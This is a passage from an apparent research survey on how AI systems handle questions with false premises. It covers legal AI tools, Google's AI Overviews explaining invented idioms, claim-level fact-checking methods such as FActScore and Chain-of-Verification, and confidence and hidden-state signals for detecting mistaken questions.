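An older test of legal products had a more encouraging result. In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and AI-Assisted Research, a tool on Thomson Reuters's Westlaw platform. For comparison, they asked GPT-4, which had to answer from memory. They registered the questions publicly in advance so that they could not choose ones they knew would cause trouble, and graded the answers by hand.

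The three products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, and the most accurate, Lexis+ AI, had an accuracy of 65%. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters had said that its tools avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content.

Of the 202 questions, 22 involved a mistaken idea of the law. Ten asked for a case that held the opposite of what a court had held, such as a Colorado case awarding attorney's fees to people who represent themselves. Another ten asked for a case supporting an absurd proposition, for example that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would have reached someone's solar panels. The other two were about the career of a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten.

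Accuracy was higher on these 22 questions than in any other category. When asked for a case showing that negligent government action can violate due process rights, Lexis+ AI replied that intentional interference can violate them but negligence cannot, and cited cases for both points. In a question from a different category, it also corrected an outdated assumption about how long employees have to sue over retaliation for reporting fraud against the government. Magesh and colleagues looked for signs that the tools had hallucinated by agreeing with a mistaken user. They found such signs in only 6% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, 3% of Ask Practical Law AI's and none of Westlaw's.

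This apparent contradiction with the news test comes partly from Magesh and colleagues' more generous rule for refusals on false-premise questions. They counted "I cannot find any information on this topic" as correct, but "I cannot provide you with any information on this topic" as a refusal. The first reply suggests that the thing may not exist, but neither explains what is wrong with the question.

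The rule matters most for Ask Practical Law AI, which refused to answer the overwhelming majority of the false-premise questions. It can't explain all the results, because Magesh and colleagues report that Lexis+ AI, the Westlaw tool and GPT-4 often corrected the premise outright. GPT-4 did so without documents to consult, so search wasn't necessary. There were only 22 of these questions, however, so each one changes a tool's score by 4.5 points.

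The wording of the questions probably helped as well. The printed examples for the first two groups begin "I'm looking for a case", which is close to asking "Is there a case that says this?", and "No" is a good answer to that. The asker is mistaken about the law, but the request hardly presupposes anything false, because people can look for something without assuming it exists. It also suits a search tool, since finding nothing is evidence that the case doesn't exist. In contrast, "Why did Justice Ginsburg dissent in *Obergefell*?" assumes that she dissented, so the tool can't simply answer "No".

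The Wilgarten questions are closer to the Ginsburg one. In an exchange that Magesh and colleagues reproduce, someone asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions written by Judge Wilgarten, which presupposes that he exists and wrote some. The tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real 2010 decision from a federal court in Virginia. Magesh and colleagues think the search matched "Luther" in the question to the plaintiff, William Luther, and "judge" to the nine appearances of that word in the short order.

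Judge Brinkema wrote that decision, so the tool's own source contradicted its answer. The answer also contradicted itself, because its next sentence implied that the decision was by a Judge Ellis, whose earlier ruling was under discussion. Nor was the decision notable, since it was unpublished and only one document outside the case's own history had ever cited it. Still, the link led to a real case, and a promise of "hallucination-free linked legal citations" strictly covers only that.

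Ask Practical Law AI often refused to answer the 22 test questions, so its acceptance of Ginsburg's nonexistent dissent in *Obergefell* looks unusual. Its database holds legal guides rather than court opinions, which may be why it so often found nothing. *Obergefell* is famous enough for such guides to discuss it, so the tool probably had some material to build an answer from.

The wording could also be responsible. "I'm looking for a dissent by Justice Ginsburg in *Obergefell*" contains the same mistake but allows the reply that there isn't one. Putting both versions to the same tool would help distinguish the two explanations, which a single reply from a trial run can't do.

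These results are for products as they were in 2024. LexisNexis released a second-generation version of its tool soon after Magesh and colleagues finished testing the first.

### Google explains sayings that nobody says

Google's AI Overviews are short summaries, written by its Gemini models, that appear above the ordinary search results. In April 2025, people discovered they could invent a saying, type it into Google followed by "meaning", and get a confident explanation. The best-known example was "You can't lick a badger twice", which, according to the overview, means you can't trick someone a second time. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* added several more. According to the overview for "You can't golf without a fish", the fish might be a golf ball, because of its shape.

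A search of this kind presupposes that the phrase is an established saying. But it isn't absurd to ask what a new phrase means, and readers interpret unfamiliar metaphors all the time. A second article from Android Authority partly defends Google on this ground, noting that new expressions keep appearing and are hard to tell from nonsense. The interpretations were often reasonable guesses, but the claim that people use these phrases was false. When Simon Willison searched on 23 April for "A swan won't prevent a hurricane", which he had just made up, the overview began by calling it a saying. One extra sentence saying that the phrase doesn't seem to be an established expression would have corrected the premise without changing the interpretation.

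Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025) points out that Google's own results page for an invented phrase carried a notice that there were no results for those exact words. The lack of results is strong evidence that the phrase isn't a common English idiom, because people would have used and explained a common idiom on many web pages.

The overviews relied instead on pages that shared a few words with the phrase. Willison's overview linked to two articles about "black swan" events, which are rare and unforeseen, and one of the articles was about a hurricane. Straight Arrow News' *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts* describes a search for "milk the thunder", where the overview cited a page about odd English phrases. The page explained "steal someone's thunder" and "crying over spilt milk" but didn't contain "milk the thunder". A later search for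 the same phrase produced completely different sources, so the choice of source seems to have been fairly arbitrary.

Google replied that for nonsensical or "false premise" searches, its systems try to find the most relevant results in the limited material available, and that an overview sometimes appears to give helpful context. It described the problem as one of "data voids", or topics with little relevant information on the web. It said it had made changes to stop overviews from appearing on such searches.

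In a post about earlier errors, Google (2024) had already named nonsensical queries as an area to improve, giving the example "How many rocks should I eat?" It added that practically nobody had searched for this before screenshots of the answer spread online. The changes announced in 2025 did not fully work. PC Gamer's *AI Overview is still 'yes, and'-ing completely made up idioms* describes overviews that still explained invented phrases after the restriction.

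Withholding the overview is a form of abstention. It prevents a made-up explanation and leaves the user with the ordinary results. But a filter for data voids responds to how little has been written about a topic, not to whether the question's premise is true. It might catch the badger question, and perhaps the one about Judge Wilgarten, but it would be unlikely to catch the one about Ginsburg, because many web pages discuss *Obergefell*. It could also remove the overview from a sound question about an obscure subject.

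These examples don't show how often AI Overviews accept a false premise, because people post the funny failures and not the searches where nothing odd happened. General accuracy figures don't help much either. The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) reports that Google rejected one accuracy study partly because it used SimpleQA, a set of questions that doesn't reflect what people search for. Every SimpleQA question must have a single indisputable answer, and a search for the meaning of an invented saying has none, so even a perfect score would reveal little about how AI Overviews handle such searches.

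Few people search for invented sayings except to test Google. Misheard sayings are a more realistic case, as Android Authority notes. The page that Google cited for "milk the thunder" contained the phrase "steal someone's thunder", so the most useful reply to someone who had misremembered that phrase would have been to offer the correct version.

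## Can checking the answer expose a mistake in the question?

A model can still misuse the material that search gives it, so many systems also check the finished answer, usually one claim at a time, and then score or revise it. Checking can expose a false premise if the answer repeats it. An answer to "Why did Justice Ginsburg dissent in *Obergefell*?" might begin by saying that she dissented, and a check of that claim could show that it is false. But if the answer gives only her supposed reasons, the system may never check whether she dissented.

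### Scoring an answer claim by claim

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced a way to score long answers that mix true and false statements. They split an answer into "atomic facts", which are short sentences with one piece of information each, and look each one up in a source such as Wikipedia. If A is the set of claims in an answer y, and C is the source, the score is

f(y) = (number of claims in A that C supports) / (number of claims in A)

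A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers. The average excludes abstentions, so a model can raise its score by declining to answer hard prompts.

Min and colleagues had people check biographies that three systems wrote of 183 people. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and Perplexity AI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Checking by hand cost $4 per biography, so they also built an automatic version that retrieves Wikipedia passages for each claim and asks a language model whether the claim is true. Its best variants came within two percentage points of the human scores. The systems are from 2022 and 2023, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the method is still widely used.

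SAFE, a 2024 method by Wei and colleagues, extended the idea to other topics by using Google Search. It first splits the answer into facts. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) describes the next step, in which SAFE rewrites each fact to make sense on its own, for example by replacing "she" with "Justice Ginsburg". SAFE then discards facts irrelevant to the question, searches for the rest, and judges whether the results support them.

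FActScore measures only precision, the share of an answer's claims that are supported, so a very short answer can get a perfect score. SAFE's remedy was to set a target number of supported facts, K. VeriScore, another 2024 method, adopted this too, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) gives its formulas. If S is the number of supported claims, then

precision P = S / |A|, recall R = min(S / K, 1), F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

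The choice of K affects F1 a lot. In results that *HalluLens* (2025) reports, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8, but an F1 of only 73.5 with K = 64. GPT-4 Turbo's F1 was 95.0 with K = 64 and 66.4 with K = 178.

Many later versions make the process cheaper. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of FActScore. VeriFastScore, according to *ElementCheck* (2026), trains a small model to extract and check all the claims in roughly one pass. Others change the size of the unit being checked. *DeepFact* (2026), for example, gives one verdict for each sentence instead of one for each atomic fact. VeriFact (2025) also lists the facts that a good answer should contain, though *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) notes that such systems still mostly target precision.

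VeriFact's change might help with false premises. If the reference set for the Ginsburg question included "Ginsburg joined the majority", an answer that left out that fact would lose points. But the person or model compiling the set would first have to notice that the question was mistaken.

### Five claims about Justice Ginsburg

Suppose a model gives an answer with four background facts and the claim that Ginsburg dissented. Another answer replaces that claim with a fifth background fact. Both answers are hypothetical, but all the background facts are true, and a model could easily present them as her reasons for dissenting.

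| Claim | Answer that says she dissented | Answer that only gives reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*. | Not supported | Not in the answer |
| The Constitution does not mention marriage. | Supported | Supported |
| The ruling struck down bans that voters had approved. | Supported | Supported |
| The vote was five to four. | Supported | Supported |
| Ginsburg had criticised *Roe v. Wade* for going too far, too fast. | Supported | Supported |
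| Some state legislatures had already legalised same-sex marriage. | Not in the answer | Supported |
| Share of claims supported | 4/5 = 80% | 5/5 = 100% |

The answer on the right scores higher although it is just as misleading, and arguably worse because the false premise is harder to spot. The answer on the left still scores 80% because FActScore gives every claim the same weight. The claim that she dissented has no more effect on the score than the vote tally, although the whole answer depends on her having dissented.

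A premise correction might make two claims, that Ginsburg did not dissent and that she joined Justice Kennedy's majority opinion. Both are true, so its precision is also 100%. But with K set at 5, its recall is 2/5 and its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.4 / 1.4, or about 57%. The answer that says she dissented gets an F1 of 80%, and the one that only gives reasons gets 100%. A developer who used this measure to choose among the three would therefore pick the most misleading answer and rank the correction last. The correction would score higher if it went on to describe the real dissents, or if a grader set a lower K for questions that need only a short reply, but neither happens automatically.

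A model may also invent reasons, for example that Ginsburg thought legislatures should define marriage. That account of her view of the case is unlikely to appear in a reliable source, so a good lookup should mark the claim as unsupported. An answer with five such claims could score 0%. The check would then flag a bad answer without revealing the mistake in the question. A developer who saw the score might conclude that the model needed better sources on Ginsburg's opinions.

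### Whether the premise becomes a claim

A system that reads "She dissented because she wanted legislatures to decide" might extract "Ginsburg dissented" as a separate claim or keep the whole sentence as one claim. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, point out that splitting has no clear endpoint. A sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York gives one claim for each state, but a system could also extract "California exists". The sentence takes that last claim for granted, and checking claims of this kind could expose a false premise. Extracting all of them would be slow, and almost all would be true.

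The answer may not contain the question's false premise in any form. GPT-5's reply to the news question about Jesse Jackson Jr. gave only his birth name. That is one claim, and it is true, so the reply scores 1/1. Splitting the reply into smaller claims wouldn't expose the false premise.

One possible solution is to give the system the question as well as the answer. Metropolitansky and Larson's method, Claimify, does this, and it adds implied information to a claim in square brackets. If someone asks about celebrities' views on the Middle East and the answer contains "John has called for peace", Claimify may extract "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]." From an answer about Ginsburg's views on marriage, it might extract "Ginsburg thought legislatures should define marriage [when she dissented in *Obergefell*]". The false premise would then be part of the claim,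 and a lookup could refute it. Metropolitansky and Larson added the question to most of the other methods' prompts for their comparison, so other methods could share this advantage.

However, Claimify adds this context to make claims clear, not to test the question. When Metropolitansky and Larson measured whether extracted claims followed from their source, they counted the question as part of the source, so a claim that took a false premise from the question would pass. That is reasonable for a test of extraction, but the 99.0% of Claimify's claims that passed are faithful to the question and answer together, and both could be wrong.

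The brackets matter because a claim can be true on its own and false in context. For example, Ginsburg had criticised *Roe*, but that is not why she dissented. Metropolitansky and Larson tested for this problem in answers from Microsoft Copilot. For each extracted claim, they wrote a fuller version with all the context, then searched for evidence on both versions. Across four extraction methods and two search engines, 6.5% to 8.2% of claims had support in the short form but not in the fuller one. The rate could be much higher for false-premise questions, where a misleading answer may consist mostly of such claims.

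Other methods add only certain kinds of context. *TriQua* (2026) explains that SAFE resolves pronouns and definite references, while VeriScore adds places and times. Replacing "her dissent" with "Justice Ginsburg's dissent in *Obergefell*" could put the false premise into a claim, but only if the answer mentions her dissent.

Systems also miss claims that answers plainly make. In Metropolitansky and Larson's comparison, VeriScore covered only 56.1% of the checkable pieces of information in the answers, while Claimify covered 87.6%, SAFE 87.4%, and a method called DnD 92.2%. VeriScore's low figure is surprising because, as *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) recounts, its developers objected that SAFE's relevance check throws away checkable claims. The comparison tested how SAFE extracts and rewrites facts, apparently without that check, so the complete method may cover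 less than 87.4%. Claimify is also Metropolitansky and Larson's own method, and they compared the methods on a single dataset.

Min and colleagues' annotators could label a claim "irrelevant", which lowers the score. A common reason was that the claim depended on an earlier one that was unsupported. About 14% of InstructGPT's claims got this label, mostly for that reason. If an answer said that Ginsburg dissented and then described her dissent, an annotator could label the description irrelevant. But the annotator looks for the unsupported claim earlier in the answer, and the false premise may appear only in the question.

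### Whether the lookup refutes it

Once a system treats "Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*" as a claim to check, it needs evidence against the claim and a checker that uses the evidence properly. Large models can do the checking, but checking a biography's 26 to 41 claims against five documents each takes 130 to 205 separate checks. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a much smaller checker that reads one document and one claim and outputs whether the document supports the claim.

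Most of MiniCheck's new training data came from GPT-4. In one procedure, GPT-4 wrote two sentences for each fact in a claim, which supported the fact only when combined. It then wrote one document that included both sentences and others that left one out. Training on these documents taught the small model to mark a claim as unsupported when part of the evidence was missing. Across ten datasets, the best MiniCheck model reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. (Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, so guessing gives 50%.) Running the whole test cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

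MiniCheck has only two labels, supported and unsupported. It therefore labels "Ginsburg dissented" unsupported both when the document lists her with the majority and when it discusses marriage licences without mentioning her. That label is reason enough to remove the claim from the answer, but not to tell the user that the claim is false, since retrieved documents leave out many true facts.

VeriScore avoids this problem by labeling contradicted and inconclusive claims separately. But researchers often merge the two labels when they compare methods, as *DeepFact* did, because they want to know whether the answer has support. The distinction matters more for questions, because a model should correct a contradicted premise but at most warn about an inconclusive one.

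MiniCheck's rule for combining documents also favours false premises, because it counts a claim as supported if at least one document supports it, even if others contradict it. Suppose the search returns an official list of which justices joined which opinion, and a blog post that wrongly puts Ginsburg among the dissenters. The claim that she dissented would pass because of the blog post. Alansari and Luqman warn that methods of this kind are extremely sensitive to the quality of their evidence, and accepting support from a single document makes them more so. Requiring all the documents to support the claim would be no better, because most true claims appear in only some of them.

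A source may also provide evidence against a premise by omitting it. When Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity AI's unsupported claims, they classed 23.3% as errors that a reader could find only by reading a whole Wikipedia page, often because the page would have mentioned the fact if it were true. For example, Perplexity AI had said that the actress Julia Faye was in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, but neither her page nor the film's mentions the other. FaStFact, a 2025 method, should help in these cases because it collects evidence from full web pages instead of short search snippets. A snippet from Roberts's dissent contains little about Ginsburg, while the full record lists everyone who joined each opinion.

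FaStFact also saves time by using the model's confidence to skip some searches. If the model were confident that Ginsburg had dissented, FaStFact could accept the claim without looking at the record. Checkers tend to be too lenient even when they have evidence. When Min and colleagues used ChatGPT to check claims, it mostly erred by accepting claims that the source didn't support.

### Chain-of-Verification

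A model can also check its own answer by asking itself questions about it. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, divide this into four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It reads the user's question and the draft, and writes verification questions about the facts in the draft.
3. It answers the verification questions, in the best-performing versions without seeing the draft.
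4. It revises the draft to agree with those answers.

All four steps use only prompting, with no special training or search. The model answers the checking questions without the draft in the prompt because models tend to repeat mistakes that appear there. In one example, the user asks for politicians born in New York and the draft includes Hillary Clinton. The model then generates a question about where Clinton was born and answers Chicago, and the revised list leaves her out.

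The most thorough version of the method raised the FActScore of Llama 65B, a model from 2023, from 55.9 to 71.4 on biographies. On questions like the one about politicians, only about 17% of the names in the model's lists were correct, but it answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly. So it often had the right fact but failed to use it in a longer answer. Separate questions might also expose false premises. A model that explains Ginsburg's dissent may still answer correctly when asked how she voted.

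Whether checking exposes the mistake depends on which question the model generates. For a draft that says Ginsburg dissented because she wanted legislatures to decide, it could generate "Why did Ginsburg dissent in *Obergefell*?" That repeats the false premise and may well get the same answer as before, so the check would find no inconsistency. "Did Ginsburg dissent in *Obergefell*?" doesn't assume anything false, but Dhuliawala and colleagues found that models tend to answer yes to yes/no questions even when the stated fact is wrong. ChatGPT gave the correct birthday of Fumio Kishida, a former prime minister of Japan, when asked for it, but answered yes when asked if he was born two days earlier. "Which justices dissented in *Obergefell*?" is probably the best choice, because the model has to list the dissenters, and a correct list would contradict the draft by leaving out Ginsburg.

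In a test on 55 list questions, precision was 0.22 with open verification questions and 0.19 with yes/no ones. The difference is small, and newer models may be less likely to agree with a yes/no question's premise. But the model writes the verification questions after reading the user's question, so it can easily copy an assumption from it, and the prompts don't tell it to avoid this.

*If We May De-Presuppose* (2025) addresses this problem. It verifies claims by turning them into questions, and rewrites any question that takes something for granted. For example, the claim that a Bollywood film won an Oscar in 1928 might first produce the question of which film it was. The method instead asks whether there were Oscars that year, then whether a Bollywood film won one, and only then which film. The paper reports that this improved claim verification. For Ginsburg, the same approach would ask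 whether she dissented before asking why. But it starts from a claim rather than the user's question, so it would still need a claim that mentions the dissent.

The method can also fail because the model is wrong about the fact. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that Chain-of-Verification may confirm incorrect answers without external data, so it combines the method with retrieval. If a model has wrongly learned that Ginsburg dissented, asking it again in a separate prompt will probably produce the same answer, but a retrieved document might correct it. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggested adding search for the same reason.

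### What the user learns from the revision

Even if the system finds that Ginsburg did not dissent, its answer still has to include that correction. Many revision methods are designed only to remove the error. Lamba and colleagues define mitigation as a method that "improves or trims" an output after the model produces it, and trimming would leave the user believing the false premise.

If the system deletes the false claim that Ginsburg dissented and keeps the answer's other four claims, the score rises from 4/5 to 4/4, or 100%. But the remaining text still reads as a list of reasons for her dissent, and a later check would miss the mistake because the only false statement it could have caught is gone.

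The most thorough version of Chain-of-Verification works similarly. For each fact in the draft, the model decides whether it is consistent, partly consistent or inconsistent with the verification answers. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' prompt templates, consistent facts and the consistent parts of others are copied out, but nothing is written after "inconsistent". The system then combines the remaining facts. In another version, the model rewrites a passage using the verification answers, but the template doesn't include the user's original question. The model could find that Ginsburg joined the majority without seeing that the user had said otherwise.

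Much of the measured improvement came from deletion. In the biography test, the number of facts per answer fell from 16.6 to 12.3 as the score rose. Multiplying these counts by the scores suggests that supported facts fell from roughly 9.3 to 8.8 per answer, while unsupported facts fell from roughly 7.3 to 3.5. Deletion works well in a biography because the reader loses little when a wrong date disappears. It also works for removing Clinton from the list, since the user had never said that she was born in New York. But when the mistake came from the user, deletion isn't enough, because the user needs to know about it.

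Some checkers give a revising model too little information. MiniCheck, for example, doesn't show which part of a claim is wrong. If it rejects "She dissented because she wanted legislatures to decide", the error could be in the dissent or the reason. If the revising model treats the reason as the error, it will look for another reason. Splitting the sentence into separate claims would show where the error is. *MiniCheck* found that splitting didn't consistently improve accuracy and recommends against it because of the cost, though it notes that splitting makes errors easier to locate.

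A developer could easily fix part of this by giving the revising model the user's question and telling it to point out any refuted claim that came from the question. A current chat model might do this without being told to. Llama 65B had no training in following instructions and mostly imitated the examples in its prompt, so its behaviour isn't a good guide to what a newer model would do with the same evidence.

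### How often this works

To correct the user, a system has to turn the premise into a claim, refute the claim, and mention the refutation in its reply. If it turned 60% of false premises into claims, refuted 80% of those claims, and mentioned 50% of those refutations (invented figures), it would correct 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 24% of false premises. Refuting every claim would raise that only to 30%. Better evidence and better checkers, which have had much of the attention, would therefore do little for false premises if the other two rates stayed low.

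No published experiment seems to measure these rates by running FActScore, SAFE, Chain-of-Verification or a similar method on answers to false-premise questions. The original tests don't provide these rates either. Min and colleagues asked for biographies of people who all had Wikipedia pages, so each request's main premise, that the person existed, was true. Dhuliawala and colleagues used the same kind of request, along with trivia questions and lists that had known answers, such as politicians born in Boston. Dhuliawala and colleagues also note that they addressed only directly stated errors.

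For now, the argument that answer checking can correct a false premise rests on how the methods work. Whether it does so on a particular question depends largely on how the answer happens to be worded. An answer that begins "She dissented because..." gives the checker something to refute, while one that begins "Her reasons were..." may not. The closest experiment appears to be in *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, which avoids this dependence by checking the question's presuppositions.

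## Do confidence and internal states reveal a false premise?

Uncertainty estimation uses signs that the model is unsure, either in its output or in its activations, the numbers that the network computes while producing an answer. A developer can then withhold the doubtful answers. Unlike answer checking, which can only test what an answer says, this method needs no claim to look up. For it to help with "Why did Justice Ginsburg dissent in *Obergefell*?", the signs would have to differ from those for the same question about Chief Justice Roberts, who did dissent.

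### Four measures of confidence

The simplest measure is token probability. A model gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability that depends on the question and the tokens before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, but the product shrinks as the answer gets longer, so researchers often average the logarithms instead. For a question x and an answer with tokens y₁ to y_T, the average confidence is

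p̄ = exp( (1/T) Σ ln P(y_t | x, earlier tokens) )

The question appears in every term, so p̄ measures how predictable an answer is once the model has read the question and its false premise. Repeating "dissent" and "*Obergefell*" may even raise an answer's score, because copied words are easy to predict.

SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method by Manakul and colleagues, samples several answers to the same question from a model and flags sentences in one answer that the others contradict. The method relies on the intuition, described in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), that a model's answers agree with each other more when the model has learned the subject.

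Samples can differ in wording and still agree in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this by sampling ten answers and sorting them into clusters. Two answers share a cluster if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same answer. If p(c) is the probability of cluster c, the semantic entropy is

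SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

A simpler version uses the share of samples in each cluster as p(c) and works about as well. SE is 0 when all ten samples agree and ln 10, or about 2.30, when they all differ.

The fourth approach is to ask the model how likely it is to be right. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether an answer it has given is true. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the model's estimate of the probability that it can answer the question correctly, and it doesn't require a proposed answer.

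Farquhar and colleagues compared several of these measures on 30 combinations of models and tasks. They used AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a random wrong one. Semantic entropy reached 0.790, P(True) 0.698, and an entropy that ignored meaning 0.691. Later work has mostly reduced the computation that semantic entropy requires. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance, and *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) predicts the entropy from a single internal state without extra samples. Both methods estimate semantic entropy, so they should miss the same errors it does.

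### Samples that agree and samples that scatter

Suppose a model answers the Ginsburg question ten times. The table gives the semantic entropy for four invented sets of answers.

| Ten sampled answers | SE |
|---|---|
| Nine say she wanted legislatures to decide, one says she joined the majority | 0.33 |
| Nine say she joined the majority, one says she wanted legislatures to decide | 0.33 |
| Five say she joined the majority, five say she wanted legislatures to decide | 0.69 |
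| Ten give ten different reasons for her dissent | 2.30 |

In the first row, SE = −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.095 + 0.230, or about 0.33. This is 14% of the maximum, so the answer would pass most thresholds. *HalluScan* (2026) describes low semantic entropy as "suggesting factual grounding", but here nine of the ten answers are false. The second row has the same entropy, although nine of its answers correct the user, because the formula depends on the sizes of the clusters and not on their content.

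The last row would trigger a warning, and withholding the answer would spare the user an invented reason. But the warning means only that the model is unsure. A model that knew Roberts had dissented but had forgotten why could also produce ten different reasons and score 2.30. A developer can't tell from the score whether the model should correct the question's premise or search for the reason.

The third row is the most frustrating, because half of the samples contain the correction. A system that compared them could detect that they disagree about whether Ginsburg dissented at all. SelfCheckGPT might do this if the draft said that she dissented, since other samples would contradict that sentence. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) tests single claims in a similar way. It sorts the samples into those that support a claim, contradict it or do neither, then computes the entropy across these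 groups. However, if every sample supports the claim that she dissented, the entropy is 0, and no outside evidence can raise it because the method uses only the model's own output.

Farquhar and colleagues say that the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. They aim to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another random draw could give a different one. They also chose a version of the SQuAD reading test without its unanswerable questions because, they say, these are designed to induce mistakes and don't in practice cause confabulations. If that is right, such questions tend to produce answers like those in the first row. False-premise questions could well do the same, but the experiment doesn't show it.

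Consistent errors seem to be common even on ordinary questions. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five pairs of models, each a base model and a version further trained as a chat assistant, on 22,267 trivia and factual questions. The chat versions made 10 to 35 times as many errors with an average token probability of at least 0.95. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question that had produced one of these confident errors, 68.4% of the errors recurred with the same false name or fact. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on the base models but 0.51 on the chat versions, which is close to guessing.

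That conflicts with Farquhar and colleagues, who got 0.78 to 0.81 across several families of chat models. Sampling may explain some of the gap, because Huang and colleagues used a lower temperature, which makes unlikely words rarer and so makes samples agree more. They also focused on errors the model made with high confidence, so their result is best read as a warning about confident errors in particular.

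Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, measured uncertainty on false-premise questions. They took facts that two Llama 2 chat models could recall, such as Einstein's 1921 Nobel Prize, and altered a detail, for example by asking what he won the 1920 prize for. They report that uncertainty separated bad replies from good ones with an AUC above 0.9 on the larger model. But their measure puts all the correct answers in one cluster and each incorrect answer in a cluster of its own, so it can't be computed without the answer key, and the score already includes part of what it is supposed to predict. The two measures that didn't use the key were far less effective. The test also compared replies to false-premise questions only with each other, so it doesn't show whether uncertainty separates these questions from sound ones.

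### Wrong answers and unanswerable questions

A system that withholds doubtful answers does not distinguish between a good question that the model may get wrong and a question that it should not answer as asked. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested whether the same signal can detect both problems.

Wagner used five models: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 in sizes 3B, 7B and 14B. The "B" stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Each model answered up to 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions from SelfAware, a 2023 benchmark. This gives three cases: answerable questions the model got right, answerable questions it got wrong, and unanswerable questions.

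For each question, Wagner recorded two output signals: the average token probability of the answer and the model's uncertainty about the answer's first token. Wagner also recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and then trained a small classifier on each source to predict correctness or answerability. A classifier trained on activations is called a hidden-state probe.

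The output signals predicted correctness fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.84, but predicted answerability poorly, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.67. The probe predicted answerability with AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99. Wagner plots the three cases on two axes. The average positions for Gemma, in standardised units, are as follows.

| Case | Answer confidence | Answerability score from the probe |
|---|---|---|
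| Answerable, answered correctly | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, answered wrongly | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

The points form an L because confidence separates correct answers from the other two groups but hardly separates wrong answers from unanswerable questions, while the answerability score separates unanswerable questions from the rest but hardly separates correct answers from wrong ones. The probe might have grouped correct and wrong answers together only because Wagner had labelled both "answerable", so Wagner retrained it without any wrongly answered questions. It still placed those questions much closer to the correctly answered ones than to the unanswerable ones.

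The probe could get most of its 0.99 by recognising the style of question, so the score alone does not show that these models have an almost perfect internal sign of a bad question. SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources and use different vocabulary, and many of the unanswerable ones are philosophical. Wagner trained a classifier only on the words in each question, without a language model, and it reached 0.87.

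A second control used the same sentence templates to ask about invented countries and real ones. A probe trained on SelfAware scored 0.76 on these questions, which suggests that it had learned something besides vocabulary. Ordinary answer confidence scored higher, at 0.90, because Gemma was less sure of its answers about countries that didn't exist. Wagner ran this control on only one model, but the result suggests that low confidence may reveal a false premise when the question names something invented. A question about the fictional Judge Wilgarten might produce a hesitant answer, while a false premise about Ginsburg and *Obergefell* might not, because both are real and familiar.

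### Real questions with false presuppositions

CREPE is a fairer test because its sound and false-premise questions come from the same Reddit forum. Wagner gave each of the five models 500 questions of each kind. The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC across the models for how well each signal separated the two kinds.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Average token confidence | 0.49–0.58 |
| Classifier trained on the confidence signals | 0.50–0.58 |
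| P(True) | 0.54–0.58 |
| P(IK) | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking whether the question has a false premise | 0.43–0.67 |
| Words of the question alone | 0.59 |
| Probe trained on SelfAware | 0.65–0.70 |
| Probe trained on CREPE | 0.69–0.73 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.74–0.78 |

The last method uses the difference between the average activations for false-premise and sound questions as a direction, and scores a new question by how far its activation lies along that direction.

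Confidence identified false premises no better than a classifier that saw only the question's words. These models answered false-premise questions about as confidently as sound ones. The wording of P(IK) may also hurt its performance, because the model has to say whether it can answer the question correctly. A model that had learned that Ginsburg joined the majority could reasonably answer yes, because it could correct the user, or no, because there was no dissent to explain.

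Asking directly about the premise removes that ambiguity, but the models still judged most questions to be sound. The average probability Qwen2.5-7B gave to a question having no false premise was 0.93 for sound questions and 0.84 for questions with a false premise. Qwen2.5-3B did worse than chance.

The activations contain more information about false premises than the models' replies do, but much less than SelfAware suggested. An AUROC of 0.75 means that the score would put a random false-premise question and a random sound one in the wrong order a quarter of the time. Wagner set a filter to answer at most 15% of false-premise questions. On held-out questions, it answered 7% to 9% of those with false premises, but only 9% to 27% of the sound ones. The filter rejects too many sound questions to be of much use, so the probe is better suited to choosing which questions to check more closely.

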